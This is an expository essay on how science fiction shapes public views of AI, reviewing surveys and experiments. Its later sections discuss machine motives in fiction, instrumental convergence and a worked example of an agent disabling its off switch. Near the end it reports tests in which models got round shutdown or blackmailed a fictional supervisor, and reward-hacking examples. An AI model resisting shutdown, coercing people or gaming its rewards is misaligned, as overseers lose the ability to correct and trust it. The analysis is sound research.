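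People who watched more science fiction were more likely to support terraforming and mind uploading. For terraforming, the link was indirect. Frequent viewers felt more immersed, and people who felt more immersed were more supportive. They also tended to think that both technologies were likely. Support for mind uploading was linked directly to how much people watched, with no detectable role for immersion. Following science news predicted support for each technology and belief that it was likely, and did so more strongly than watching science fiction.

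The survey is correlational, as the researchers stress. Someone who already likes the idea of living on Mars may watch more films set there. Anyone who watched science fiction less than a few times a month also automatically scored zero for immersion, so the score partly measures viewing, and it is harder to tell what immersion adds beyond that.

The survey found no relationship between how much film and television people watched overall and their views on either technology. Gerbner's original theory gives most weight to total viewing, so this result fits better with a later version in which each genre cultivates its own beliefs. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more favourable, even though much science fiction on these subjects is grim. In one episode of *Black Mirror*, for example, a man keeps uploaded minds imprisoned as servants. Researchers therefore can't assume that frightening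 stories make viewers afraid, and surveys about AI itself have to measure the direction of the effect.

### Film titles as shorthand

A story used as shorthand works differently because nobody has to believe it or even remember it. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) reports that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people first asked whether he meant something like the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

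A film's title is quick to say, but it brings many assumptions into a conversation. *The Matrix* suggests armies of machines, a long war and two clear sides, so people start discussing who would win. A researcher who answers that real AI won't be like that spends time on robot armies, and may never get to whether developers can control what goals a system learns. Yudkowsky compares this to a debate on gun control in which the moderator introduces one speaker as a "shooting freak".

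He also says that when people hear about connecting brains to computers, they think of the Borg, the cold half-machine people in *Star Trek*, and ask whether the future will contain them. A better question would be why such a connection should make anyone less kind. These observations come from his own conversations, and he reports no count or experiment. The mechanism is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than for the other three.

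### The argument against fictional evidence

Yudkowsky's essay is best known for its argument about inference from fictional evidence, which is an invented event that someone treats, knowingly or not, as an observed case. LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence* traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003.

1. Writers choose events because they make a good story, and forecasters should choose them because they are likely. Even the most careful science-fiction writer is a storyteller first.
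2. Correcting for a taste for drama would not be enough, because a story has to follow a single path. A forecaster can say "I don't know", but a novelist has to decide what the hero is carrying. Yudkowsky parodies the alternative with a hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30 percent probability and a crowbar with 20 percent.
3. A detailed scenario is one of an enormous number of possibilities, so it takes a great deal of evidence just to single it out as worth discussing. Someone who begins by asking whether AIs will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped that work.
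4. People who know that a story is invented still reason from it as if it had happened somewhere. They hear "Suppose we build a very smart AI" and reply that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*.
5. Events in a story therefore should not count as cases from which to generalise, and people have to argue the question on other grounds.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third uses a figure of speech from information theory, in which each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. Yudkowsky calls the capsules a 100-bit proposition that needs about 98 bits of evidence before anyone should consider it. Nobody has measured these figures, but his point that most of the evidence is needed just to justify considering an idea doesn't depend on them.

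The fourth premise, a claim about psychology, is the most open to challenge. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody hid in a fallout shelter on the date of Skynet's attack, but claims that people treat the film like a historical case from another planet. Green and Brock's results give this some support, since readers drew similar conclusions whether a story was labeled fact or fiction. But a person who mentions *The Terminator* may simply mean "dangerous AI" and infer nothing from the plot, which is perhaps unhelpful shorthand but not an error of reasoning.

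Yudkowsky allows one exception to the conclusion. He once caught himself defending a claim about intelligence by pointing out that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel had lost most of his hardware. The character is fictional, so his condition isn't evidence for the claim. But Vinge's choice to write him that way may be weak evidence of what Vinge, a computer scientist as well as a novelist, expected. It deserves about as much weight as a passing remark by Vinge, and less if the plot needed a weakened character.

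### Five likely steps

To see the trouble with detail, suppose that each step in the following story has a 70 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The figures are only illustrative, and the running total is the chance that every step so far has happened.

1. A government connects an AI system to its nuclear weapons (70 percent).
2. The system has an aim that its developers did not intend (49 percent).
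3. Officers discover this and try to switch it off (34 percent).
4. The system launches missiles to stop them (24 percent).
5. The survivors never regain control (17 percent).

Each step is more likely than not, but the whole story has about a one in six chance of happening. After the second step, the chance is already slightly below one half. A listener who accepts each step as it comes may still think the whole story is probable.

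The third step makes the story more convincing, because without it the system launches its missiles for no stated reason. Yet the version without that step must be at least as likely, because it covers every launch in the longer version as well as launches with other causes. People commit what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy when they judge a detailed event to be more likely than a less detailed one that includes it.

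The same arithmetic applies to a researcher's scenario, as it did to Carlsmith's six premises. The 17 percent is the chance of this particular story, and the chance of any AI takeover is higher. A takeover could also happen without nuclear weapons or without anyone trying to switch the system off, so refuting one story rules out only one route.

### Sound uses of fiction

Yudkowsky argues that borrowed stories stop people from using their own imaginations. This is his answer to an objection he raises himself, that there is no need to start from nothing if novelists have already thought hard about the future. Tversky and Kahneman also suspected that having one compelling scenario in mind makes it harder to think of others.

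But people can also go wrong because they have no scenario in mind. Tversky and Kahneman note that people tend to consider an event impossible when they can't think of how it might come about. They cite a study of flood plains in which managers worried only about floods as large as those they had recently seen. There has never been an AI takeover, so a person who relies on experience alone won't think of one. A story can at least make people consider the possibility, and forecasters can then look for evidence about it outside the story.

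Fiction can also work as a thought experiment, an imagined case that tests an idea. *Colossus*, in which a computer keeps the peace by threats, is a counterexample to the claim that a machine is safe as long as it does what its builders asked. One coherent counterexample is enough to refute that claim, even if it is invented. But such films, however many there are, can't show how often real systems would behave this way.

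A useful test of a story's conclusion is whether it still holds when a detail chosen for dramatic effect is changed. If Colossus ran a hospital instead of missiles, it could still carry out an instruction in a way nobody wanted, so the lesson holds. In *The Terminator*, the resistance wins because its leader is brave and the machines move slowly enough for it to organise. It would lose to faster machines, so the film gives no reason to expect that people could fight back.

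## What studies find about fiction and public views of AI

Watching a lot of science fiction does not seem to make the general public more afraid of AI. Several studies found no such effect, or found one only among certain viewers. Stories more clearly influence which futures people can describe. Most of this evidence comes from surveys and interviews, which seldom establish causes.

### Two American surveys

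*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020, with quotas to match the census on age, education and gender. From a list of things AI can do, 624 people (about 51 percent) ticked replacing human jobs, and 228 (about 19 percent) ticked taking over the world. People who said they got information about AI from films, television or games were no more likely than others to believe AI can take over the world.

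The team then compared people who thought entertainment media portray AI realistically with people who thought the opposite. The paper reports that the first group was 1.3 times more likely to believe that AI can take over the world, but this is a ratio of odds, and the difference in percentages is small. In the paper's counts, 108 of the 455 people who found the portrayals realistic (24 percent) believed AI could take over, compared with 33 of the 175 who found them unrealistic (19 percent). A gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The paper reports the relationship as statistically significant, probably because the test also included the many people who took neither side.

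Other differences between the two groups were larger. People who found the portrayals realistic were more optimistic about AI and more likely to think that they could feel affection for an AI. They were less likely to say that AI can replace jobs (54 percent against 69 percent). Their optimism makes it unlikely that films had simply frightened them. They may have already believed that AI is powerful and lifelike, and so found films about such machines realistic.

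Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, had stronger data because they surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of the same people again that autumn. Both times, people rated their support for developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI altogether. The team combined the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support). In the first survey, people also reported how often they watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked about new technology.

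In a University of Delaware announcement of survey findings, Brewer said that science-fiction fans were particularly favourable to developing AI. Among people who didn't watch the genre, 55 percent were in favour. But fans may differ from other people in education, income or interest in technology. When Brewer and colleagues adjusted for such differences, watching science fiction predicted neither support in the first survey nor whether someone's support rose or fell by the autumn.

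Support rose about a third of a point more among people who followed technology news nearly every day than among people who seldom did. Of the 114 news stories the team analysed from those months, 55 percent presented AI as a source of progress and 33 percent as a danger that might get out of control, so regular followers of the news were probably hearing more good than bad.

Watching science fiction was related to support only in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, regular viewers of science fiction had a predicted support score of 2.89, compared with 2.30 for non-viewers. Among people who ignored technology news, viewing made almost no difference. But regular viewers who often talked about technology had a lower predicted score (1.77) than those who never did (2.65). Brewer and colleagues suggest that menacing machines are a better topic of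 conversation than friendly ones, so talking about films may reinforce the frightening examples.

These combined effects are tentative. Together they explain less than 1 percent of the variation in attitudes, and the scores above describe people at the extremes of two scales, while the average respondent was near the bottom of both. The team had predicted the result for news but made no prediction about talkative fans. Questioning people twice makes existing enthusiasm for AI a less likely explanation for the results, but another event between March and September 2020 could have affected talkative fans more than other people.

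The first survey also asked people what came to mind when they thought of AI. Eleven percent mentioned science fiction, most often *The Terminator* or Skynet, which 35 people named. People who mentioned science fiction were neither more nor less supportive of AI than others with similar backgrounds and media habits.

### Experiments

To test whether fiction causes an attitude, researchers have to control who encounters the fiction, or at least when people are thinking about it. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter controlled when people were thinking about it in a 2018 study, which they summarise on the politics site Good Authority. The study concerned autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and the weapons' supporters accuse them of exploiting fears that come from films.

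Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and tested whether the phrase "killer robots" changed their answers. They also asked which popular films and series from a list people had seen. Half the sample answered the film questions before the questions on weapons, and half answered them after. If films influence opinion, the people asked about films first should be more hostile to the weapons, because they have just been thinking about the films.

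Neither the phrase nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more strongly so if they had answered the film questions first. The link between lifetime viewing and opposition is only a correlation, since people chose their own films. The effect of question order is better evidence of causation because the researchers controlled the order, but it appeared only among the most devoted viewers. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

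A film can also make a machine seem less strange. Appel and colleagues showed some people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and showed others a different film. Those who saw the robot film understood humanoid robots more clearly afterward. People with a clearer understanding tended to connect such robots more closely with themselves, and those who did so were more open to them. The experiment shows that the film caused the clearer understanding, but the links with personal connection and openness are correlations. A film about a robot massacre might have had a different effect.

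These studies seem to disagree partly because they asked about different things. Someone can support AI in hospitals and oppose it in missiles, so the science fiction fans who liked AI in Brewer's study could have the same views as those who opposed autonomous weapons in Young and Carpenter's. The studies also measured exposure to fiction differently. Nader's team asked where people got information about AI, Brewer's asked how often they watched science fiction, and Young and Carpenter asked which titles they had seen. On Brewer's measure, a person who watches *Star Trek* every week counts the same as one who watches *The Terminator* every week.

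### Comparisons between countries

Most of this research is American, and opinion elsewhere can be very different. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), an early British survey, asked a representative sample about eight common narratives about AI. Four were hopeful: AI might lengthen lives, free people from work, provide perfect companionship or strengthen a country's military power. In the four fearful ones, people lose their humanity, their usefulness or their contact with one another, or AI becomes more powerful than they are. Narratives about automation were the best known, followed by the one in which AI becomes more powerful than humans. A quarter of the sample thought AI meant robots.

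Most of the eight narratives caused more concern than excitement, according to *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021). At least one of the hopeful narratives must therefore have worried people more than it excited them. Longer lives or tireless servants may trouble readers even when a novelist sees them as good.

Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. They asked what feelings the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind and sorted the answers into groups that could overlap, so one answer could count as both worrying and exciting. They also asked people who had heard of AI whether it would be mostly good or mostly bad for society in the long term.

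| Country | Worrying | Exciting | Mostly good | Mostly bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 31% | 17% | 18% | 14% |
| Canada | 33% | 14% | 20% | 15% |
| United States | 30% | 15% | 21% | 17% |
| France | 31% | 10% | 18% | 14% |
| South Korea | 14% | 6% | 23% | 8% |
| Brazil | 21% | 23% | 38% | 7% |
| Nigeria | 11% | 25% | 37% | 4% |
| India | 9% | 36% | 51% | 8% |

People in India and Nigeria were far less worried than people in the four countries where people worried most. Differences between the samples may explain some of this gap. The Indian and Nigerian respondents to the online survey were mostly men and were on average more than ten years younger than the Americans. Kelley and colleagues also warn that members of Indian survey panels are unusually inclined to give answers they think others will approve of. South Koreans were neither very worried nor very excited, and they were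 the most likely to call AI useful.

The survey can't show whether films contributed to these differences. Across all eight countries, 40 percent of people said they had learned about AI from films or television shows, 42 percent from television reports and 45 percent from social media. One American wrote that AI in fiction "ALWAYS ends badly". The researchers classed a mention of Skynet as futuristic and counted the answer as worrying only if it also expressed a worry, so the first column of figures doesn't measure how many people had *The Terminator* in mind.

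Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, asked about fiction directly. In December 2022 and January 2023, they surveyed about 500 people each in France, India, Japan and the United States on four narratives from the British survey, adapted to military AI. In all four countries, respondents most often said that the narrative in which AI provides smarter weapons had influenced their thinking. The machine uprising came second everywhere except Japan, where it had little influence. Among Japanese respondents, 34 percent said that none of the four had influenced them, compared with 9 percent of Indian respondents.

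More than a quarter of the Indian respondents named Indian films, such as the robot films *Enthiran* and *Ra.One*. These films' plots resemble the robot uprisings in English-language films, so a local film industry does not necessarily supply different ideas. Despite Japan's friendly fictional robots, such as the cartoon hero Astro Boy, most Japanese comments about military AI were negative, and several people objected to war itself.

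Many people in all four countries worried that people would use AI for bad purposes or that it would malfunction, rather than that it would rise up. Bode and colleagues suggest that the Terminator image may therefore be less influential than researchers often assume.

They also asked whether popular culture had affected people's views on regulating such weapons. In India 57 percent said yes, as did 51 percent in the United States and 39 percent in France, while about half of Japanese respondents were unsure. These answers show only whether people think popular culture affected their views, and Bode and colleagues make no claim about whether it did. When asked for an explanation, between 42 percent (in the United States) and 76 percent (in Japan) said they didn't know.

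### The imagination gap

People can describe a future in detail without expecting it to happen. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) distinguished the futures that students described from the ones they expected. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Only 15 said they liked science fiction. They interviewed 30 of the students between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025.

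Each student first imagined a bad future and a good one involving AI and robots, regardless of how likely those futures were. In a separate part of the interview, the student said what would probably happen. If interviewers had asked only about the future in general, they could not have told whether a student who described a robot war was predicting one.

Students easily imagined bad futures, such as burning cities, wars between people and robots, and machine dictatorships. One mentioned the film *WALL-E*, in which machines do everything and people have nothing useful left to do. About a third of the students sometimes gave a title instead of a description (one student's whole answer was "Like the Matrix!") and relied on the interviewer to fill in the rest.

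Students' descriptions of good futures with AI were mostly short and vague. Students hoped that AI would cure diseases or improve education, but few could say what living in such a world would be like. The most common theme was ease, with robots that cook and clean and houses that obey spoken commands. The good futures resembled the present, while the bad ones involved the collapse or transformation of society. Vicsek and Pinter use the term "AI futures imagination gap" to describe how people can imagine bad futures with AI in detail but good ones only vaguely.

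Some students did describe a good future in detail, so the gap did not hold for everyone. They drew on video games, news about AI and their own use of it. A few borrowed from films, sometimes from the pleasant scenes before the trouble starts.

Vicsek and Pinter attribute the gap to a shortage of stories about good futures, and some students agreed. But bad futures may be easier to describe regardless of what people have watched. A war is a single event that everyone recognises, while a good society has to work in many ways at once. Researchers could test the explanation by giving some students detailed stories about good futures and seeing whether they then describe such futures better than other students do. The interviews had no such comparison, so they are much stronger evidence of the gap among these students than of its cause.

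Fifty of the 60 students interviewed mentioned fiction without prompting. Only eight said it had not influenced them, and seven of those eight had mentioned it too. The students did not necessarily believe the films they mentioned, but they had clearly absorbed the plots, including those of films they had never watched. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Others knew the plots from friends or from jokes online.

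If people who never watch science fiction pick up its plots anyway, surveys that compare viewers with non-viewers will find little difference between them, even if the stories have affected both groups. Brewer's survey found no overall effect, which shows that frequent viewers' opinions of AI are not much different from everyone else's, but we can't tell from this what Americans would think of AI if nobody had ever made such films.

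Students usually did not expect the film plots to happen, but thought that milder versions of the same problems could be real. A student might dismiss a robot dictatorship but still worry about people becoming too dependent on machines. Only six considered science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two considered it highly realistic. Students typically thought the films exaggerated something true. Many thought that the extreme versions could not happen for another 100 or 200 years. A few became more positive about AI because the films seemed so one-sidedly gloomy.

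In the 2021 and 2022 interviews, films were often students' main source of ideas about AI. Many had used nothing more advanced than Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which they didn't consider real AI. By 2024, many had used ChatGPT or image generators, and they talked more about job losses, misinformation and unfair automated decisions. Some said using AI had shown them how exaggerated the films were, while others thought the films were more believable now that a machine could converse so well. The second set of interviews involved different students, who had also seen three more years of news, so the change can't be attributed to personal use alone.

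Vicsek and Pinter argue that people who can't picture a good future will find it hard to work towards one. They recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to find how to get there. AI experts who tried this produced detailed positive visions. It is unclear whether students like those in Budapest would do the same, or whether richer visions would change what anyone does politically. Sixty urban students are too few and too similar to represent Hungary, let alone other countries, although none of them mentioned specifically Hungarian science fiction.

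### Recent polls and their causes

Recent polls of public fear are largely about work and the economy. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* found in a poll that 39 percent of UK adults saw AI as a risk for the economy and 20 percent as an opportunity. Poll results that the computer scientist Elena Simperl presented in *More fear than hope* (2026) show majority support for slowing AI down to protect jobs and for guaranteed retraining. Simperl notes that the public pays much less attention to AI than specialists do, and that the messages that do reach the public, especially women, are mostly about risks.

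These gloomier-sounding figures do not show that fear has risen since 2020, when 49 percent of Nader's American sample were optimistic about AI and 20 percent were pessimistic. The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, and a person can expect AI to damage the economy and still be optimistic about medicine.

If fear has risen, films are an unlikely main cause. *The Terminator* had been famous for decades by 2020, and in Brewer's survey viewing did not predict changes in attitude. Films are also a poor explanation for fear of job loss. Films about AI usually concern war, rebellion or love, and in Nader's survey people who considered such films realistic were less likely than others to say that AI can replace jobs. Films may still affect how people picture the worst case once they are worried for other reasons.

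News is a more likely influence on public views of AI than fiction. In Brewer's survey, following the news was associated with growing support at a time when most coverage was favourable. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites a later study of newspaper headlines that found more coverage of AI, and more negative coverage, after the launch of ChatGPT. If people's views reflect the balance of what they read, following the news could have made Americans more supportive in 2020 and people more worried since. Testing this would require repeating Brewer's survey.

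Most people hear AI companies' warnings through the news, so the effect of the warnings is hard to separate from the effect of the news coverage. Brauner and colleagues mention an argument by Neri and Cozman (2019) that experts' public statements can make people more aware of extreme risks, even without an incident. A warning from a company that sells AI might be more convincing because it seems to go against the company's interest, or less convincing if people take it for advertising. To measure the effect, researchers would have to record which warnings people had heard and track their opinions afterwards.

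Experts as a group are less worried than the public. Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate possible developments, drawn from a list of 71 that included AI coming to consider humans a threat. Overall, the experts saw less risk and more benefit, although they thought the developments more likely to happen. Films may not explain the public's greater concern, because the two groups also differ in knowledge, values and how much they stand to gain from AI.

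Using AI seems to affect what people worry about more than how much they worry. In Nader's survey, the groups who had used the most AI were also the most optimistic, but they were younger and better educated and may have had other reasons for optimism. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT considered AI riskier. The Budapest students who had used such systems relied less on films and talked more about jobs and misinformation, which are also common in the news. So news and personal experience together explain the current concern about work better than fiction does, though no study has measured all these influences in the same people over time.

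## Why the machine turns on people: hatred, awakening and indifference

People can worry about AI without knowing why a machine would turn on them, but a story needs a reason, and the best-known stories give different ones. In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the computer AM hates humanity. Skynet in *The Terminator* defends itself against people who could destroy it. HAL in *2001* puts its mission ahead of its crew. Researchers mostly worry about a fourth possibility, a system that harms people because its goal gives no weight to their welfare.

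### Hatred, mission and indifference

AM began as one of several computers that the great powers built to run a world war too complicated for human generals. It woke up, joined itself to the others and killed everyone except five people, whom it has been torturing for 109 years. AM resents its makers for giving it a mind that it could use only to fight. It tortures the five purely out of this resentment, and goes to great trouble to keep them alive so that the torture can continue.

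HAL's motive is harder to identify. "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it," it tells the astronaut Dave Bowman, in the same calm voice it uses to play chess. The sequel, *2010* (1984), offers an explanation. HAL's designers built it to report information truthfully, but officials then ordered it to hide the mission's purpose from the crew. HAL could not do both and broke down. It bears the crew no grudge, and better orders might have prevented their deaths.

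The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of what indifference could look like. People ask a future superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person tumours, because this is the fastest way to test its drugs and not because it has anything against them. Yudkowsky made the same point in a much-repeated line, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", and added that people are made of atoms the AI could use for something else.

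Hatred needs more explaining than indifference does. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that even an alien would probably have evolved, so it might well compete for food or resent cheats. An AI need not care about either. He repeats Yudkowsky's example of old pulp magazine covers, which showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a giant insect would be attracted to the same women as the artist. A writer who gives a computer a desire for revenge may be making the same mistake. But Bostrom was writing a decade before chatbots that learn from human text, which could pick up the grudges it contains.

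### Skynet's motive in the first two films

Commentators often use Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, as their example of a machine that hates. In a 2021 podcast, the journalist Kelsey Piper described films of this kind as ones where robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity". Eden's report for policymakers, *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), calls Skynet malevolent and contrasts it with the indifferent AI discussed in serious research. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, checked the films' dialogue for evidence that Skynet hates people, in an essay on whether to use the *Terminator* comparison when explaining AI risk.

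The dialogue in the first two *Terminator* films does not support the idea that Skynet hates people. In the first film, the soldier Kyle Reese explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat" and decided on extermination in a microsecond. In *Terminator 2*, a reprogrammed Terminator explains that Skynet takes over strategic defence, learns very quickly and becomes self-aware. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, Skynet fights back by firing its missiles at Russia, because it knows that the Russian counter-attack will kill its enemies at home. Neither speaker mentions hatred. As skluug suggests, people may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which an agent of the machines makes an impassioned speech comparing humanity to a disease.

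Reese doesn't mention any attempt to shut Skynet down, so in his version it acts on a prediction about what people might do, whereas in the second film people try to shut it down first. Reese was also born after the war and is repeating what others told him. But he has every reason to think the worst of Skynet, and he still describes its attack as calculated.

skluug goes further and calls the plot a case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. That is only partly right. The films never reveal what Skynet wants to survive *for*. The military built it to defend the United States, and it destroys the United States in order to stay on. In the research argument, survival is useful because it serves some other goal, and the films leave that goal out.

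Eden's contrast between malevolence and indifference also leaves out a system that gives no weight to people's welfare but closely monitors what they might do to it. Bostrom notes that people could be threats to such a system as well as a source of materials. An indifferent machine that faced threats from people might therefore behave much as Skynet does.

### The chess robot and the off switch

The standard argument for this conclusion starts with a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals from being changed and acquire resources, unless their designers took care to prevent it. A robot whose purpose is to play good chess can't play while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says that a nine-year-old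 nephew understood this easily, though adults in lecture audiences had stood up red-faced to object. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a post on Omohundro's website, adds that the robot could use money for chess books and tutors, and could copy itself so that losing one copy would matter less.

Bostrom turned the argument into two general claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake). A brilliant machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. The second, instrumental convergence, is that whatever its final goal, an agent can usually pursue it more effectively by staying in operation, keeping the same goal, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and gathering resources.

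Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an urge like hunger. Most adults file a tax return every year because not filing would get in the way of other things they want, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

For example, suppose an agent's only goal is to finish translating an archive. If it keeps running, it has a 90 percent chance of succeeding, but there is a 50 percent chance that its operators will switch it off before it finishes. It could disable the switch, but the time this takes would lower its chance of success by five percentage points.

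- If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.
- If it disables the switch, its chance is 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85.

An agent that picks the option with the higher number disables the switch. The calculation doesn't include a fear of death, and the agent need not feel anything.

More generally, let *p* be the chance of success if the agent keeps running, *q* the chance of shutdown and *c* the amount by which disabling the switch lowers the chance of success. The agent succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *q*) if it leaves the switch alone and *p* − *c* if it disables the switch. Disabling it therefore gives the agent a better chance whenever *c* is less than *pq*. Here *pq* is 0.45 and *c* is 0.05.

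### What the calculation depends on

In each row of this table after the first, a single change to the example reverses the result and makes leaving the switch alone the better option.

| Situation | Leave the switch | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| The chance of shutdown is only 5 percent | 0.855 | 0.85 |
| There is an even chance that operators notice the tampering and stop the agent | 0.45 | 0.425 |
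| After a shutdown, an identical copy finishes the job | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| The agent counts overriding its operators as a loss of 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The example also assumes that the agent knows about the switch, can disable it and chooses its actions by comparing their results, and that its goal takes time to achieve. *The Veto Variable* (2026) centres on this last assumption and argues that an early shutdown hinders any goal that requires continued operation. It concedes that this gives the agent an incentive but does not predict what the agent will do, because the incentive may be tiny compared with other considerations.

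In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general version, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out. Thornley's agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. If it has consistent preferences and plans ahead by working out what it would do at each later step, it will reliably try to prevent the press when it prefers what would happen without one, and to cause the press when it prefers what would happen after one. The theorem applies equally to a machine that would rather be off, so it fits poorly with the idea that machines want to stay alive.

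The proof also assumes that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad questions this with the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it if left alone, but drops it when asked. An agent could likewise prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The last row of the table describes a crude version of such an agent.

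### Objections from philosophers

Gallow accepts in *Instrumental Divergence* that many things would be useful to have, but argues that an agent won't necessarily try to get them. Being a billionaire would help with many of Gallow's projects, but Gallow doesn't plan to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. A superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop on the way to gather resources.

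Gallow then tests the thesis mathematically. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are entirely unknown, and treats them as a random draw from all the desires it could have, including desires about how things come about as well as how they end. Between any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more than two, Sia is biased towards options that leave less to chance and options that keep further choices open, and in many decisions towards keeping its current desires.

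None of these amounts to a wish to survive. Gallow's example is a game in which Sia can either stop safely or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Because playing leads to more choices, most possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, and a randomly chosen Sia will probably do so. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but is "mostly false".

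This result is consistent with the calculation about the archive, which assumes a single goal that takes time. Sia might just as easily want to obey operators or dislike being on. The disagreement is about which kind of agent developers are likely to build. A random draw is a strange model of how they build one, since companies train systems to do jobs, and most jobs require a system that is running. Gallow acknowledges the worry that training a system for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task, but sets it aside for the sake of argument. Training can also give a system other values, such as respect for instructions, that weigh against finishing the job whatever the consequences.

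Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people tend to conflate: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents will therefore seek power, and that they will seek so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for an AI takeover needs the third claim, but most of the evidence is for the first. Thorstad, for example, could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Getting from the first claim to the third requires showing that an AI would have no such scruples, or that they would be too weak to stop it.

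In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that most goals favour keeping options open, but only for a certain kind of model. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown. Shuffling the rewards among the states at random puts the highest reward on shutdown only one time in ten, so the agent usually does better by avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad objects that the result depends on how one counts. His example replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has ninety states and there are nine others, the highest reward is in Dreamland about nine times in ten, so most agents should go there and stay. Most people would reply that a sensible agent would see hardly any difference between one sheep-counting state and another. But that reply assumes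 something about what the agent values, and the theorem was supposed to work without any such assumption.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis against both critics. Tarsney agrees that the thesis often predicts little, because it may be impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. An option that brings more money but fewer allies, for example, would suit some goals and not others. The thesis becomes more informative when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome it preferred. On this view, the thesis predicts little about a translation program but would predict much more about a system in Skynet's position, with a nuclear arsenal already under its control.

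Experiments on shutdown have had mixed results. In widely reported tests, models blackmailed a fictional supervisor. In a larger study, which Thorstad examines in detail, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2 percent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When told that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 resisted 2 percent of the time.

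These models may simply have been trying to finish their assigned work, not to preserve themselves. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that resistance in three leading models disappeared when the instructions explained how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the models that shutdown would lead to their deletion and replacement by a more capable system, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of death. The first result still matters, because several models got around shutdown by default when it would have stopped them from finishing their assignment.

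### How training produces unintended aims

The argument so far has taken the agent's goal as given. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding some behaviour over other behaviour, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and what the system learns may differ from what they intended.

This can happen because the reward itself is wrong. Thorstad describes an agent rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomato plants it could see, which learned to put a bucket over its head. The coin-collecting agent's reward was fine, but it learned the wrong goal. The same happened to an agent that had learned to open chests with keys. In an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

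Thorstad doubts that such examples reveal much about more advanced systems, because the agents were very simple and today's language models interpret what people mean well. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

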